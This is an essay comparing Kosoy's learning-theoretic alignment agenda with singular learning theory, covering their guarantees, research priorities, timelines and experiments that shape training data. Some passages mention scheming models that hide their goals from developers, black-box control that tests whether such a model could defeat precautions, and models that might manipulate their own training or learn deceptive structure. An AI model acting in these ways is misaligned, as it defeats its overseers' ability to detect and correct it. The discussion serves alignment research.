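Murfet cited a subtler prediction, which he had derived from the free energy formula in 2023. In some stages of training, the loss should stay roughly constant while the LLC falls. His group found one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression. In one of these stages, the trace of the Fisher matrix did not seem to show the change.

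This is compatible with what Ji and colleagues found, because they used the whole Fisher matrix, not just its trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in different directions. If the curvatures change from 100, 1 and 1 to 102, 0 and 0, the trace stays at 102, but the number of curved directions drops from three to one. λ then falls from 3/2 to 1/2 if the loss does not change at all in the other two directions. A researcher could have noticed this by counting curved directions, without estimating an LLC. Murfet answers that one could track thousands of quantities, and that without SLT nobody would know in advance which of them signals a change in how the network computes.

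The two did agree on a test. Murfet asked whether verified, non-trivial findings about what fine-tuning does to a model would reduce Greenblatt's scepticism. Greenblatt said that a notable improvement in predicting models' later behaviour, even in a subset of cases, would change his view substantially. Murfet conceded that "the proof is in the pudding and the pudding has yet to arrive". He and Wang have since used LLCs to influence which bracket rule small transformers learn, which is a form of control, though not yet over behaviour that anyone considers dangerous.

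Greenblatt also doubted that researchers could properly test methods that rely on a model's internals. The most worrying models scheme, meaning they hide their real goals from their developers, and nobody has such a model to test these methods on. *Black-box control* avoids this problem. Its users assume that the model is trying to cause harm, then test whether it is capable enough to defeat their precautions. Like Kosoy, they judge a system by its worst case, but they rely on tests of capability and need no theory of agents.

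### Proving a guarantee for a feasible agent

The LTA succeeds if someone proves a guarantee, under assumptions people can check, for an agent that real computers can run. Kosoy compares such a proof to a security proof in cryptography, which typically shows that anyone who could break a protocol could also solve some other problem, such as factoring very large numbers. The protocol might still be breakable, but only if factoring is easier than mathematicians believe, so people can question that one simple assumption instead of the complicated protocol.

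Kosoy admits in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a proof of alignment would rest on assumptions that might be false. For example, a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, because the proof assumes a random password and an attacker has only 366 birthdays to try. People would likewise have to check that the assumptions of an alignment proof hold in the actual machine, and Kosoy expects this to require knowledge from fields such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.

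Checking the assumptions behind a proof may be harder for an AI than for a cryptographic protocol. Cryptographers have tested their assumption about factoring for decades by trying to factor large numbers. Infra-Bayesian theorems assume that at least one hypothesis is true, which in Kosoy's traffic example means that the average number of leisure trips stays the same. A city could count trips for two years and reject the assumption if the average rose from 1,000 a day to 1,100. But a steady count would not prove that residents will keep to the same average under untried traffic-light timings. The assumption is a claim about generalization beyond the data, so a proof that relies on it would need support from experience.

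A critic put a stronger version of this worry to Kosoy. In the critic's example, a designer assumes that the forces on a bridge will stay below some value K and proves that the bridge will stand, but it collapses because of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up into a large swing. Kosoy replied that a proof covering all forces below K would also cover resonance, even if the designer had never heard of it, because resonance follows from the equations of motion. The critic answered that the designer would then have failed to find a proof, or would have found one only by making an unrealistic assumption, and expected the same to happen with AI.

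Kosoy agreed that people short of time might have to combine unrealistic models with data and informal reasoning. But engineers can calculate how much a conclusion weakens when an assumption is slightly false, then check that the actual error is within an acceptable margin. In the two-armed bandit of Aryal and colleagues, the agent that always pulls arm 2 relies on a reward probability of at least 0.4. If the true minimum is 0.39, its guaranteed average reward falls only to 0.39. There is no such margin when the environment contains a trap, because one small error can make the agent lose everything it could have earned afterwards.

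The LTA would clearly succeed if it produced a learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, has hypotheses rich enough for the real world, copes with traps and has low regret against a benchmark worth meeting. Engineers would also have to confirm that the algorithm's assumptions hold on the real machine. The LTA would clearly fail if someone proved that no feasible algorithm of this kind exists, or if every guarantee needed conditions that the real world violates.

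Infra-Bayesianism could also fail by proving too little. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees then available were "pretty weak", though it says the theory plausibly brings us closer to better ones. Kosoy's √N bounds for bandits are stronger, but nobody knows how to achieve them efficiently in general. A proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can do so would be a major advance for Kosoy, but SLT researchers could not use it to find out what a trained transformer has learned.

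Kosoy accepts evidence of progress short of a final proof. She builds a theory from plausible assumptions, then takes richness, fit with other bodies of knowledge, explanatory power and practical usefulness each as evidence that it is on the right track. SLT researchers could judge their theory in the same way. Kosoy also thinks that theory and experiment together can be extremely powerful for making predictions in new domains and at new scales, even when the theory alone gives no numbers. The two programmes' standards for progress are therefore closer than their standards for final success.

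### Would the guarantees apply to the systems people worry about?

In an online discussion about how to define alignment, a sceptic complained that theorists who try to explain why neural networks generalize avoid making the necessary assumptions about the world. The sceptic found no interesting assumption of this kind in infra-Bayesianism.

A supporter of infra-Bayesianism replied that it does make one, which is that some partial description of the world is true and useful. This could have been false, since we can imagine a world in which nobody could predict anything without modelling every particle. In the real world, simple low-level laws often produce simple patterns at larger scales, and an agent that learns one of these patterns can earn at least the reward that the pattern guarantees. The sceptic was persuaded that the real world probably allows a regret bound worth having, but still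 saw little progress in the existing work towards claims about how AI systems behave in new situations.

The supporter hoped for a guarantee "for some system we can describe", which could be a step in an argument for safety, and did not require the system to compete with neural networks. The sceptic would have counted an explanation of why neural networks work as a success in itself.

Another researcher doubted in 2025 that infra-Bayesian theorems would carry over at all to systems that can compete with large language models. The researcher thought that any competitive infra-Bayesian system would probably be a language model fine-tuned to be cautious in unfamiliar situations, which would use the theory's pessimism but few of its proofs. The researcher also saw little connection between theorems that exclude traps and the safety of language-model agents.

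Kosoy answered that she does not usually think of making language-model agents safer as a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess is a hypothetical design called Physicalist Superimitation, which would learn its user's values and act on them. She wants to create a theory of agents first, which engineers could then use as they use information theory to build communication systems. At the time, she thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. If she is wrong, a guarantee for a future design may come too late to protect anyone from the systems companies are already building.

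### Baker's combined criterion

Garrett Baker compared the two programmes in 2023 and chose SLT. Baker found the philosophy behind Kosoy's agenda insightful but objected that nobody had a working example of the agents it describes. Baker also thought infra-Bayesianism rested on too many speculative assumptions. For example, Kosoy assumes that values take the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Baker would have preferred a theory that could be applied to the human brain to find out what form human values take.

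Baker had also suspected SLT of having too little contact with real systems, until a weekend project by Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob. They measured the learning coefficient of a small network as it learned modular addition (addition on a clock face). The coefficient rose when the loss suddenly fell, as SLT predicts. Baker at first thought the results also confirmed a prediction about the loss on new cases, but later found a mistake in the calculation and withdrew that claim.

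Baker proposed keeping Kosoy's aim of proving bounds, but proving them about real deep learning systems. The eventual goal would be a theorem that limits how far the goals learned by one system can differ from those learned by another. If one system were a human brain and the other an AI, the theorem would be an alignment guarantee. Baker acknowledged that SLT had little to offer on reinforcement learning and dealt poorly with nonrealizable problems. It might also stop working once a model began to reflect on its own thinking and manipulate its training.

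Kosoy once described a simple theorem that would fit this proposal. Suppose someone proves that a particular kind of neural network can learn any function in a certain class to a given accuracy. Suppose also that what a person would conclude after a day's thought is a function in that class, and that acting on it is safe. Then a network trained to imitate the person is safe, provided small errors do no harm. Kosoy called the example trivial, apart from the theorem about networks. The critic who had raised the bridge example expected to find the linking assumptions implausible.

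Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent in 2026, so Baker's objection that no such agents exist is no longer literally true. But their agent does little to address the concern behind it. The agent learned under Knightian uncertainty only in the trap bandit experiment, where the true world was always one of four that its hypotheses already covered. The experiment therefore did not test a nonrealizable problem, the kind the theory is meant for. Aryal and colleagues also leave open how to combine their method with function approximation, the use of models such as neural networks to handle large problems. Their work does not affect Baker's objection about the number of assumptions.

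Elliott and colleagues have made some progress by extending SLT to reinforcement learning, but their theorem does not bound regret, so nobody has yet met Baker's criterion.

### Different aims, limited competition

The two programmes clearly have different aims. A better prediction of what a transformer has learned would not necessarily bring Kosoy closer to a guarantee, nor would a faster algorithm for robust Markov decision processes necessarily help anyone understand a transformer.

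The evidence that the aims compete is weaker. Baker's choice shows they can compete for a researcher's time. Kosoy wrote her 2023 restatement partly to recruit people, and said the LTA has many problems they could start on in parallel, so it would benefit from researchers who now work on SLT. AISI's call for proposals covers both programmes, which suggests they don't compete for money.

The two criteria are compatible, and one network could meet both on a small enough task. On an open 11-by-11 grid, there are only 121 × 120 = 14,520 ways to place a mouse and a piece of cheese in different squares. Researchers could use the LLC to predict how a network will learn to steer the mouse, then prove a regret bound by checking the trained network in every case. Checking every case is infeasible for a language model, so a combined result would be difficult to get there.

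One programme's success could still harm the other through side effects. Kosoy warns that a breakthrough in the theory of deep learning might make AI systems much more capable. If dangerous systems then arrived before the theory of agents was ready, success in SLT would have prevented success in the LTA. But Kosoy says some of her own research directions might carry the same risk. She also thinks alignment researchers can reasonably work on deep learning theory if they are well placed to do so and are disciplined enough to keep dangerous results to themselves.

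## Which problems each programme puts first

Kosoy wants a theory of agents before anyone designs an aligned AI. SLT researchers wanted to confirm that their measurements worked on neural networks before applying those measurements to safety. We can learn much of the order in which each group takes up problems from its published plans, but we have to infer the rest from what it works on.

### Kosoy's order: foundations, then applications

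*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists five key problems:

1. Computational limits. Researchers know how to plan efficiently for some priors, such as priors over environments with few states. But these priors exclude traps, usually do not favour simple hypotheses, and cannot describe anything as complex as the real world.
2. Guarantees for particular environments. Nonrealizability and traps both come under this heading.
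3. Value ontology, or how an agent can value things it never observes, such as how many people have malaria.
4. The agent's privileged viewpoint. A physicist who had to describe the world through observations, as AIXI does, would need equations for the colours of points on a person's retina.
5. Descriptive agent theory, which would tell us which systems are agents and what kind of agents they are.

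Kosoy ranks the foundational work as a whole above its applications, calling it "the top priority", but the numbering of the problems does not indicate their order of importance. She says that researchers can work on many of the problems in parallel and that one line of research may help with several.

The main application of the infra-Bayesian programme is Physicalist Superimitation (PSI), an informal design for an aligned AI. The AI would work out which computations in the universe are agents and identify its user as the one in close causal contact with it. It would then infer the user's goals from the user's life before the AI could influence the user, and pursue those goals more effectively than the user could.

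Kosoy's plan makes PSI "at best second priority" until the foundations are much more advanced. After that, researchers would turn the informal design into a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and then into a semi-realistic one. At first, the semi-realistic model would only have to be feasible to build in a utopian scenario, such as one where all other work on AI capabilities stopped for 100 years. Engineers would build a real system only at the end.

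Kosoy has a general argument for putting foundations first. If nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. An AI that has it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers are likely to miss it when they can't explain one of the AI's abilities. If this is right, researchers cannot safely skip any of the five problems. But if the target is large enough that a roughly aligned AI will do, designers might be able to leave some abilities unexplained.

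Work since 2023 has mostly followed the plan. In 2025 Kosoy announced two papers on foundational theory, one with Appel on infra-Bayesian regret bounds and one on ambiguous online learning. The second came out of the search for a language in which an agent could build complex hypotheses from simple parts and still plan efficiently. Aryal and colleagues observe that researchers had done substantial theoretical work on infra-Bayesianism but comparatively little to turn it into concrete agents.

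### The SLT order: validate, scale, apply

Timaeus says in its review of 2024 that it could not apply its research directly to safety until recently, because it first had to verify the basic science and scale up its techniques. The dates in its *Latest News* fit this account. The paper on estimating the LLC appeared in August 2023, and studies of how small transformers develop followed in 2024. The position paper on alignment appeared in February 2025. Papers on how a model responds to changes in its training data began to appear in April 2025, and the paper on reinforcement learning appeared in January 2026.

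The main worry about scaling was that LLC estimates for large models would need a prohibitive number of random draws. Timaeus found that a few hundred draws often gave consistent measurements even for these models. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, and later work by Ji and colleagues on a billion-parameter model suggests that Timaeus moved on to applications before it had finished validating its estimates.

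The stages also overlap. Timaeus planned to continue basic science throughout 2025 while working on two applied projects with AISI. One is about whether researchers can use SLT to distinguish a model that passes a test by rote memorization from one that has learned the skill. The other is about how far a model's parameters can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could copy them.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect progress soon in interpretability, which they call "learning to read", and patterning, which they call "learning to write". Patterning means choosing training data to produce a desired structure inside a model. In *Embryology of AI*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Murfet explains why writing depends on reading. If a complicated mechanism causes some dangerous behaviour, developers need to know how it formed and which data shaped it so that they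 can intervene earlier, because adding good examples at training step 12,000 will not remove it. Murfet compares this to synthetic biology, in which researchers who understand how an organism develops can add the right molecules at the right time to change the outcome.

### The same problems in both rankings

Neither programme has published a ranking of the six problems below. In the table, "stated" means the researchers say how they treat the problem, and "inferred" means the rank follows from what they work on or leave out.

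| Problem | Learning-theoretic agenda | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Nonrealizability | High (stated) | Low (inferred) |
| Reinforcement learning | High (stated) | A later challenge (stated), now rising (inferred) |
| Traps | High (stated) | Not on the list (inferred) |
| Deep learning theory | Low (stated) | Highest (stated) |
| Interpretability | Not on the list (inferred) | High (stated) |
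| Value specification | High for the theory of what agents can value, lower for learning a user's values (stated) | Mostly set aside (stated) |

Researchers in both programmes accept that a learner's model of the world will be wrong. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that no one believes a network trained on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, learns the exact distribution the images came from. They ask which imperfect model training will produce. Errors cause more trouble for an agent that has to act, because people respond to what it does. Aryal and colleagues give the example of human drivers learning to anticipate a self-driving car's behaviour. They call nonrealizability a central feature of advanced agents and "not an edge case".

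Traps matter to Kosoy because her agents learn while acting in the real world, where some mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, often can't be undone. Traps also make finding a nearly optimal policy NP-hard, even with a few simple hypotheses, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. SLT researchers study training, in which mistakes do little lasting harm. A network can steer a simulated mouse into a wall thousands of times, and each episode starts afresh. If companies let AI systems keep learning after deployment, SLT researchers would have more reason to study traps.

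Reinforcement learning is central to the LTA because it is the part of learning theory that deals with agents. SLT researchers took it up late, since Watanabe's theory assumes that the learner does not influence its data. In February 2025, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues called reinforcement learning "a further challenge", but added that alignment techniques would have to work for agents as well as language models. In January 2026, Elliott and colleagues published an extension of SLT to reinforcement learning. This is the largest recent change in either programme's priorities, and it brings the two closer together.

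Interpretability is less urgent for someone who designs an agent from a specification, because the designer already knows what the hypotheses are. Kosoy worries that a learner could settle on a hypothesis that is itself a hostile agent, but she proposes to address this by giving the AI starting beliefs close enough to the user's, not by inspecting it after training. Developers who already have a trained network did not choose its hypotheses, so they have to inspect the network to find out what it learned.

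Value specification is the problem of saying what an AI should want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define alignment as getting an AI to try to do what a human wants, and leave aside whose wishes should count. They worry that a network may learn something simpler than the behaviour its training data specify. Murfet illustrates this on the podcast with the Windrush scandal. Britain had allowed people from the Caribbean to settle without papers. The law later required proof of citizenship, and officials deported some of them for lacking it. In Murfet's telling, the state never intended this, but the officials applied a simpler rule than the intended one.

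Elliott and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. In their cheese experiment, the average LLC was about 203 lower for agents that headed for the corner than for agents that went straight to the cheese. If heading for the corner reduced reward by 0.01 per episode, the free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner would prefer that behaviour until it had seen about 250,000 episodes, ignoring the smaller terms.

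Elliott and colleagues use this to criticise existing theoretical guarantees of alignment, citing Kosoy among others. They write that such guarantees assume training gets "near enough" to an optimal policy that is safe. This is only partly fair to Kosoy, because a regret bound is a proof of how quickly a particular algorithm gets close to its benchmark, not simply an assumption that it will. But no such proof covers the algorithms that companies now use to train their models. Kosoy responds by looking for a better algorithm, while SLT researchers want to understand the present ones. This is probably the main reason that deep learning theory ranks so differently in the two programmes.

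Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* reflects the difference in priorities. Reinforcement learning theory has its own section with seven entries, while Watanabe's book on SLT is the last item under "Bonus materials".

### Kosoy's reasons for giving deep learning theory low priority

Kosoy says she does not prioritize deep learning theory because academics already pay it a lot of attention and because a breakthrough might make AI systems much more capable. She still lists it as one of two routes to a frugal universal prior, because transformers may already be learning with something like such a prior.

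The appeal to academic attention is an argument for dividing the work, since one more person will probably add less to a question that hundreds are already studying than to a neglected one. Kosoy uses the same argument to lower the priority of a problem in her own field, reinforcement learning theory. The problem is to find a single number that measures how hard a class of environments is to learn, as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension does for classifying examples into two groups. Dylan Foster and colleagues made significant progress on it with the decision-estimation coefficient, which Kosoy had not known about when she wrote the agenda. Appel and Kosoy then adapted the coefficient for infra-Bayesian agents. Kosoy needed the academics' work even though she ranked the problem low, so the ranking did not put her in conflict with them.

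Deep learning theory could work out the same way. It has also become better funded since 2023, now that AISI supports research on how training and inductive biases shape generalization, and Resolution has a large grant. But a crowded field may still neglect the question that matters most to Kosoy. Murfet was drawn to SLT partly because people were dissatisfied with existing theories of deep learning. If academics are not trying to find out what prior a transformer has, the size of their field is a poor reason for Kosoy to leave that question to them.

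Both groups share the goal of preventing a catastrophe, but the capability argument could lead them to disagree about whether to publish a result that would let developers train stronger models. Hoogland hopes that training will one day resemble industrial chemistry, in which engineers know what to add, how much and when. A developer could use that kind of control to make a model more honest or more capable. Timaeus publishes many of its results, whereas Kosoy would want dangerous ones kept private.

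The capability argument does not by itself explain why deep learning theory should rank below the search for a frugal universal prior, since such a prior might also provide the basis for a very powerful AI. To defend the ranking on these grounds, Kosoy would have to argue that her foundational work does more for alignment relative to the capabilities it adds. This is a claim about degree, and it may be true, since a theory of agents would also help people prove what a powerful system will do.

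### Kuhn on lists of problems

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, observed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that supporters of rival paradigms often disagree about which problems a theory must solve. A paradigm here is a set of achievements and standards that guides a field's research. One of Kuhn's examples is Newton's theory of gravity, which gave the strength of the attraction between two bodies but not its cause. Some of Newton's contemporaries rejected it because they thought a theory of motion had to explain the cause, and more accurate predictions could not settle that argument.

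The two programmes also disagree about when the work on alignment would be finished. Kosoy argues generally that people have to understand every aspect of agency, and this would include traps and the agent's privileged viewpoint. An SLT researcher might consider a particular network safe without having solved either problem. Experiments on networks cannot settle the disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what the experiments would have to establish.

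Kuhn's description does not fit in other respects. Rival paradigms, as he describes them, offer competing accounts of the same phenomena, and most of the field eventually adopts one. Murfet's account of how transformers develop and Kosoy's bounds for infra-Bayesian agents can both be correct. Neither group dismisses the other's main subject. Deep learning theory is on Kosoy's list, and reinforcement learning is now on the SLT list. Kuhn also thought that supporters of rival paradigms tend to talk past each other, but Elliott and colleagues thank Kosoy for "productive conversations" about their paper.

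It may also be too early to speak of paradigms. On the podcast, interviewer Nathan Labenz said that the chief scientist of Goodfire, an interpretability company, had recently begun calling interpretability "proto-paradigmatic" rather than "pre-paradigmatic". Goodfire and others use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can recognise. Murfet was enthusiastic about them but objected that they lack a mathematical foundation connecting them to generalization. This disagreement is about what a theory of networks has to explain, so it is closer to Kuhn's example of gravity than most differences between SLT and the LTA are.

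### Beliefs that would change the orderings

Kosoy's ordering is a bet that there is enough time. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the LTA would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would come in time, because most of the work was still to be done. Her 2025 estimate that more than 15 years probably remained made the bet look reasonable.

Many AI timelines are now much shorter. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about twice the author's previous estimate. Other forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Someone who expects full automation by then has strong reason to reverse Kosoy's ordering and start with the networks that already exist, because a theory of value ontology would probably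 come too late to influence them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which used to support Kosoy's work, went through something similar. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that between about 2012 and 2014 people at MIRI often called alignment more a mathematical problem than a programming one. The commenter says MIRI later mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time.

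Short timelines also make it harder for SLT researchers to keep to their planned order of work. In early 2025 Timaeus hoped to show safety improvements for leading models within 6 to 12 months, but expected new alignment methods to take two years or more. It had chosen a mix of projects so that some would produce results soon and others later. If very little time is left, it might have to use LLCs and related measurements on the largest models before anyone has established exactly what they measure, though it originally planned to validate them first.

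The orderings also depend on whether powerful AI will be a trained network. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) predicts transformative AI in 2 to 10 years, but expects transformers only to speed up the search for the architecture that achieves it. Some of what SLT researchers have learned about transformers could then become obsolete, though Watanabe's theorems could still apply if the new system also had many parameter settings that gave the same function. The SLT ordering would lose most of its justification only if the new system did not learn by adjusting parameters. Even then, some of the mathematics might still apply, since Murfet and Will Troiani have extended it to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program.

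Kosoy says the algorithm behind PSI may or may not resemble deep learning, depending mainly on how researchers solve the problem of computational limits. If someone showed that transformers already use a suitable prior, deep learning theory would move from near the bottom of her list to the top, because it would be the quickest way to solve her first problem.

AI's growing ability to do mathematics mainly affects how long Kosoy's plan would take. In a later review of her agenda, she wrote that the bottleneck was the number of competent researchers, because there were more problems ready to work on than people to work on them. AI may now be able to do some of that work. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, report that AI tools can write rigorous proofs from high-level sketches. Both are learning theorists, and a textbook Kearns co-wrote is on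 Kosoy's reading list, so their experience comes from a neighbouring field.

Two other reviewers connect the LTA with automated research but draw different conclusions. One complains that people talk about automating alignment research without thinking hard about what the automated researchers should do, and suggests having them solve Kosoy's problems. The other calls future AI capabilities "surprisingly well-tuned" to the agenda, but considers safety research based on AIXI overrated compared with agendas that rely on automated research. Timaeus predicted in early 2025 that automation would speed up both its theory and its experiments. But the experiments also need computing power, and Hoogland and Murfet said they could use more of it.

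How much AI would help the LTA depends on which part of the work is hard. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, finds that mathematical discovery has sped up, but it finds no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including one for multiplying matrices. Kosoy needs theorems, efficient algorithms and the right definitions, such as a language for hypotheses that is both rich and easy to compute with. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem that he knew was true and straightforward to prove from the moment he conceived of it. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to express. If the same is true of the frugal universal prior, an AI that only fills in proofs would leave Kosoy with the hardest part of the work.

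Kosoy avoids deep learning theory partly because it already gets academic attention and partly because it could advance AI capabilities. If an AI could also find the right concepts, researchers would no longer be scarce, so the first reason would matter less. But the same AI could quickly use a new theory of deep learning to build stronger models, which would make the second reason more important.

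## Where describing and designing overlap

SLT researchers study what networks learn, and they have begun trying to choose it by designing training data. Kosoy's LTA is about constructing agents, but it also includes a theory for recognizing agents that nobody designed. She also suspects that transformers may already have solved one of her main design problems.

### From a desired structure to training data

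Hoogland uses a susceptibility to predict how one property of a model will change when developers add a little data from a new source. Wang and Murfet combine many susceptibilities so that they can work backwards. They collect several measurements of a network's internal structure in a list μ, and the possible changes to its training data in a list h. A matrix χ records how much each measurement changes per unit of each change to the data. For small changes,

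dμ = χ dh.

A researcher who knows χ can use this equation to predict the change in structure, dμ, from the change in data, dh. In patterning, the researcher starts with the desired dμ and solves for dh:

dh = χ† dμ.

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of the matrix. An ordinary inverse rarely exists, because there are usually far more ways to change the data than there are measurements, so many changes have the same effect. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest of them. Suppose a single measurement rises by 3 for each unit of extra poetry and by 4 for each unit of extra computer code. To raise it by 1, a developer could add 1/3 of a unit of poetry or 1/4 of a unit of code. The formula gives 0.12 units of poetry and 0.16 of code, the combination with the lowest sum of squares.

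No change to the data can raise one measurement and lower another if both respond identically to every kind of data. If a measurement barely responds to any data, the formula gives a very large change, and the result is unreliable because the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes.

### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit of a transformer with 3 million parameters. The model has two layers of eight attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier parts of a text. Heads in the first layer record which token (word fragment) came before each position. Heads in the second layer use this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "the cat" appeared earlier and "the" appears again, the circuit predicts "cat".

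For each of the 16 heads, they measured how much the loss rises when only that head's parameters move randomly around their trained values. They then calculated how strongly each token in the training data affects each measurement. One pattern in the results, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation, links repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. According to the formula, giving more weight to the tokens that this pattern picks out would strengthen the circuit, and giving them less would weaken it.

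They retrained the model with these tokens counting 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss, using four random seeds for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, the circuit formed earlier and became stronger. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three.

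As a side effect, removing the induction tokens changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. Every change in the weights also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and a weight of 0 had the largest effect.

This is good evidence that the susceptibilities identified the right data. It is weaker evidence that anyone needed them, because a researcher who already understood induction could have picked out repeated sequences by hand. Measuring the susceptibilities also took about 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the network on one sample), roughly 500 times the 15 million or so used to train the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, and suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

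### Choosing between two bracket rules

The bracket task is a harder test, because the Nested and Equal-Count rules agree on every training string. Wang and Murfet took trained networks that followed each rule and measured how each training string affects the LLC of each solution. To favour Nested, they wanted to lower its LLC and raise that of Equal-Count. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula then says to weight each string in proportion to

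χ_EqualCount − χ_Nested,

the difference between its effects on the two LLCs.

Among the strings with the largest differences, those that raise Nested's LLC are "almost nested", like `(())))`, a valid string followed by two extra closing brackets. Those that seemed to raise Equal-Count's LLC are "almost equal", like `))()`, in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, usually with more closing brackets. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding more of these strings gives the network no direct information about which rule is right.

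Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new strings to fit these two descriptions, replaced some of the invalid training strings with them, and trained 100 networks on each dataset. In the table, accuracy is the share of ambiguous strings, such as `())(`, that a network rejects, so a network that follows Nested scores 1 and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

| Training data | Expected effect on LLCs | Measured effect on LLCs | Mean accuracy on ambiguous strings |
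|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Nested rises | Nested rises, Equal-Count hardly changes | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Equal-Count rises | Both fall, Nested much more | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as predicted. More almost-equal strings also moved the networks in the intended direction, but they did so by making Nested simpler, whereas Wang and Murfet had meant to make Equal-Count more complex.

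In both cases, the gap between the measured LLCs moved in the same direction as the networks' choices. This supports SLT's idea that training favours the solution with the lower LLC. Only the almost-nested result supports the further claim that susceptibilities can predict how the LLCs will change. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for the linear approximation. This is plausible, since the almost-equal strings replaced about two-thirds of the original invalid strings. They also did not apply the formula's weights directly. The strings that most strongly favoured Nested were valid ones they found hard to interpret, so they based the new data on invalid strings whose effects were nearly as extreme.

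The almost-nested strings may have had the larger effect because they were rarer to begin with. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal.

### Designed data without a guarantee

Patterning is a form of design, but it designs a network's training data and leaves the architecture and training algorithm unchanged, whereas Kosoy designs the learner itself. The patterning formula predicts roughly how an average over the posterior will shift, but it does not bound the error or predict what any particular network will do. A developer who needed the Nested rule and used the almost-equal data would still often get Equal-Count. Patterning therefore does not meet Baker's criterion of a proved bound for real networks.

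This method also requires an example of the structure being targeted. Wang and Murfet already had networks that followed each bracket rule, and a language model with an induction circuit. To steer training away from deception in the same way, developers would need a network that deceives, or at least data that reveal the relevant structure. Wang and Murfet propose using such data, with targets such as "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". They acknowledge that the connection between their measurements and safety needs more study.

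Working toward such a target means starting with a requirement and searching for something that satisfies it, which is close to Kosoy's desiderata-first approach. Kosoy would add a proof that a network trained on the resulting data meets the requirement.

### Descriptive agent theory

Descriptive agent theory, the fifth key problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, would identify existing agents and their goals. Kosoy hopes to use it to infer people's values from their behaviour and to study how agents can arise by accident through evolution or inside a trained network.

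The main obstacle is that any behaviour is optimal for some goal. A rock would be a perfect agent if its goal were to lie still. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued from examples of this kind that nobody can infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees, and proposes a measure that scores every possible pair of a goal and a prior by how well the system pursues the goal given the prior, minus the length of the pair's shortest description. The system's score is the highest of these.

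A strong chess program, for example, takes a lot of information to describe, but the goal of winning at chess takes little, so the program can get a high score. The goal of playing exactly the program's moves would take about as much information to describe as the program itself, so the penalty would cancel the credit. A rock cannot score highly under any goal, because its shortest description is short and no system's score can be much higher than the length of that description. Kosoy thinks of the score as roughly the number of bits in a system's shortest description that contribute to agency.

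Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent with a known prior determines its goal almost uniquely. The original version was false, though she thinks other versions might be true. Some critics object that humans do not have consistent goals. Kosoy replies that it makes sense to ask whether an AI is safe or good only if we treat people as having reasonably well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

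"Descriptive" means something different here than it does for SLT. SLT researchers predict what training will produce, and experiments can show they are wrong. Kosoy's measure only classifies a complete policy that it is given. Nobody can yet apply it to a real network, because no algorithm can compute the length of a shortest description in general. Kosoy intends to replace this length with a more practical measure of complexity once she has a frugal universal prior.

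Researchers could use both kinds of description to study agents that arise by accident. They might use SLT to explain why training favoured a certain structure, and Kosoy's theory to determine whether that structure was an agent and what it wanted.

### The frugal universal prior and transformers

Besides favouring simple hypotheses and being rich enough for the real world, a frugal universal prior has to be feasible to use. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* divides this last demand into two requirements:

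1. For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy with feasible computation, for example in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis's description and of the agent's history.
2. If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn the true hypothesis with low regret, measured against the best policy for the true environment.

Meeting all these demands at once is hard. A world of 50 objects that can each be in ten states has 10⁵⁰ states, and the standard planning algorithms take time that grows with the number of states. A short computer program could describe such a world, but programs can run for an extremely long time or forever. Cutting them off after a fixed time usually leaves a problem that is still too hard to solve.

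Kosoy is therefore looking for a language that can express the structure of the world but not computations that require too many resources. One candidate builds large environments by combining parts that do not interact and arranging processes on different timescales in a hierarchy. An agent can plan optimally in these environments in time polynomial in the length of their description. When Kosoy wrote the agenda, regret bounds for learning these environments were left for future research.

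Kosoy also finds it plausible that transformers already learn with something like this prior. If so, describing trained networks could be a step towards designing agents. Researchers could study which hypotheses the networks favour, write down that preference mathematically and try to prove regret bounds for it.

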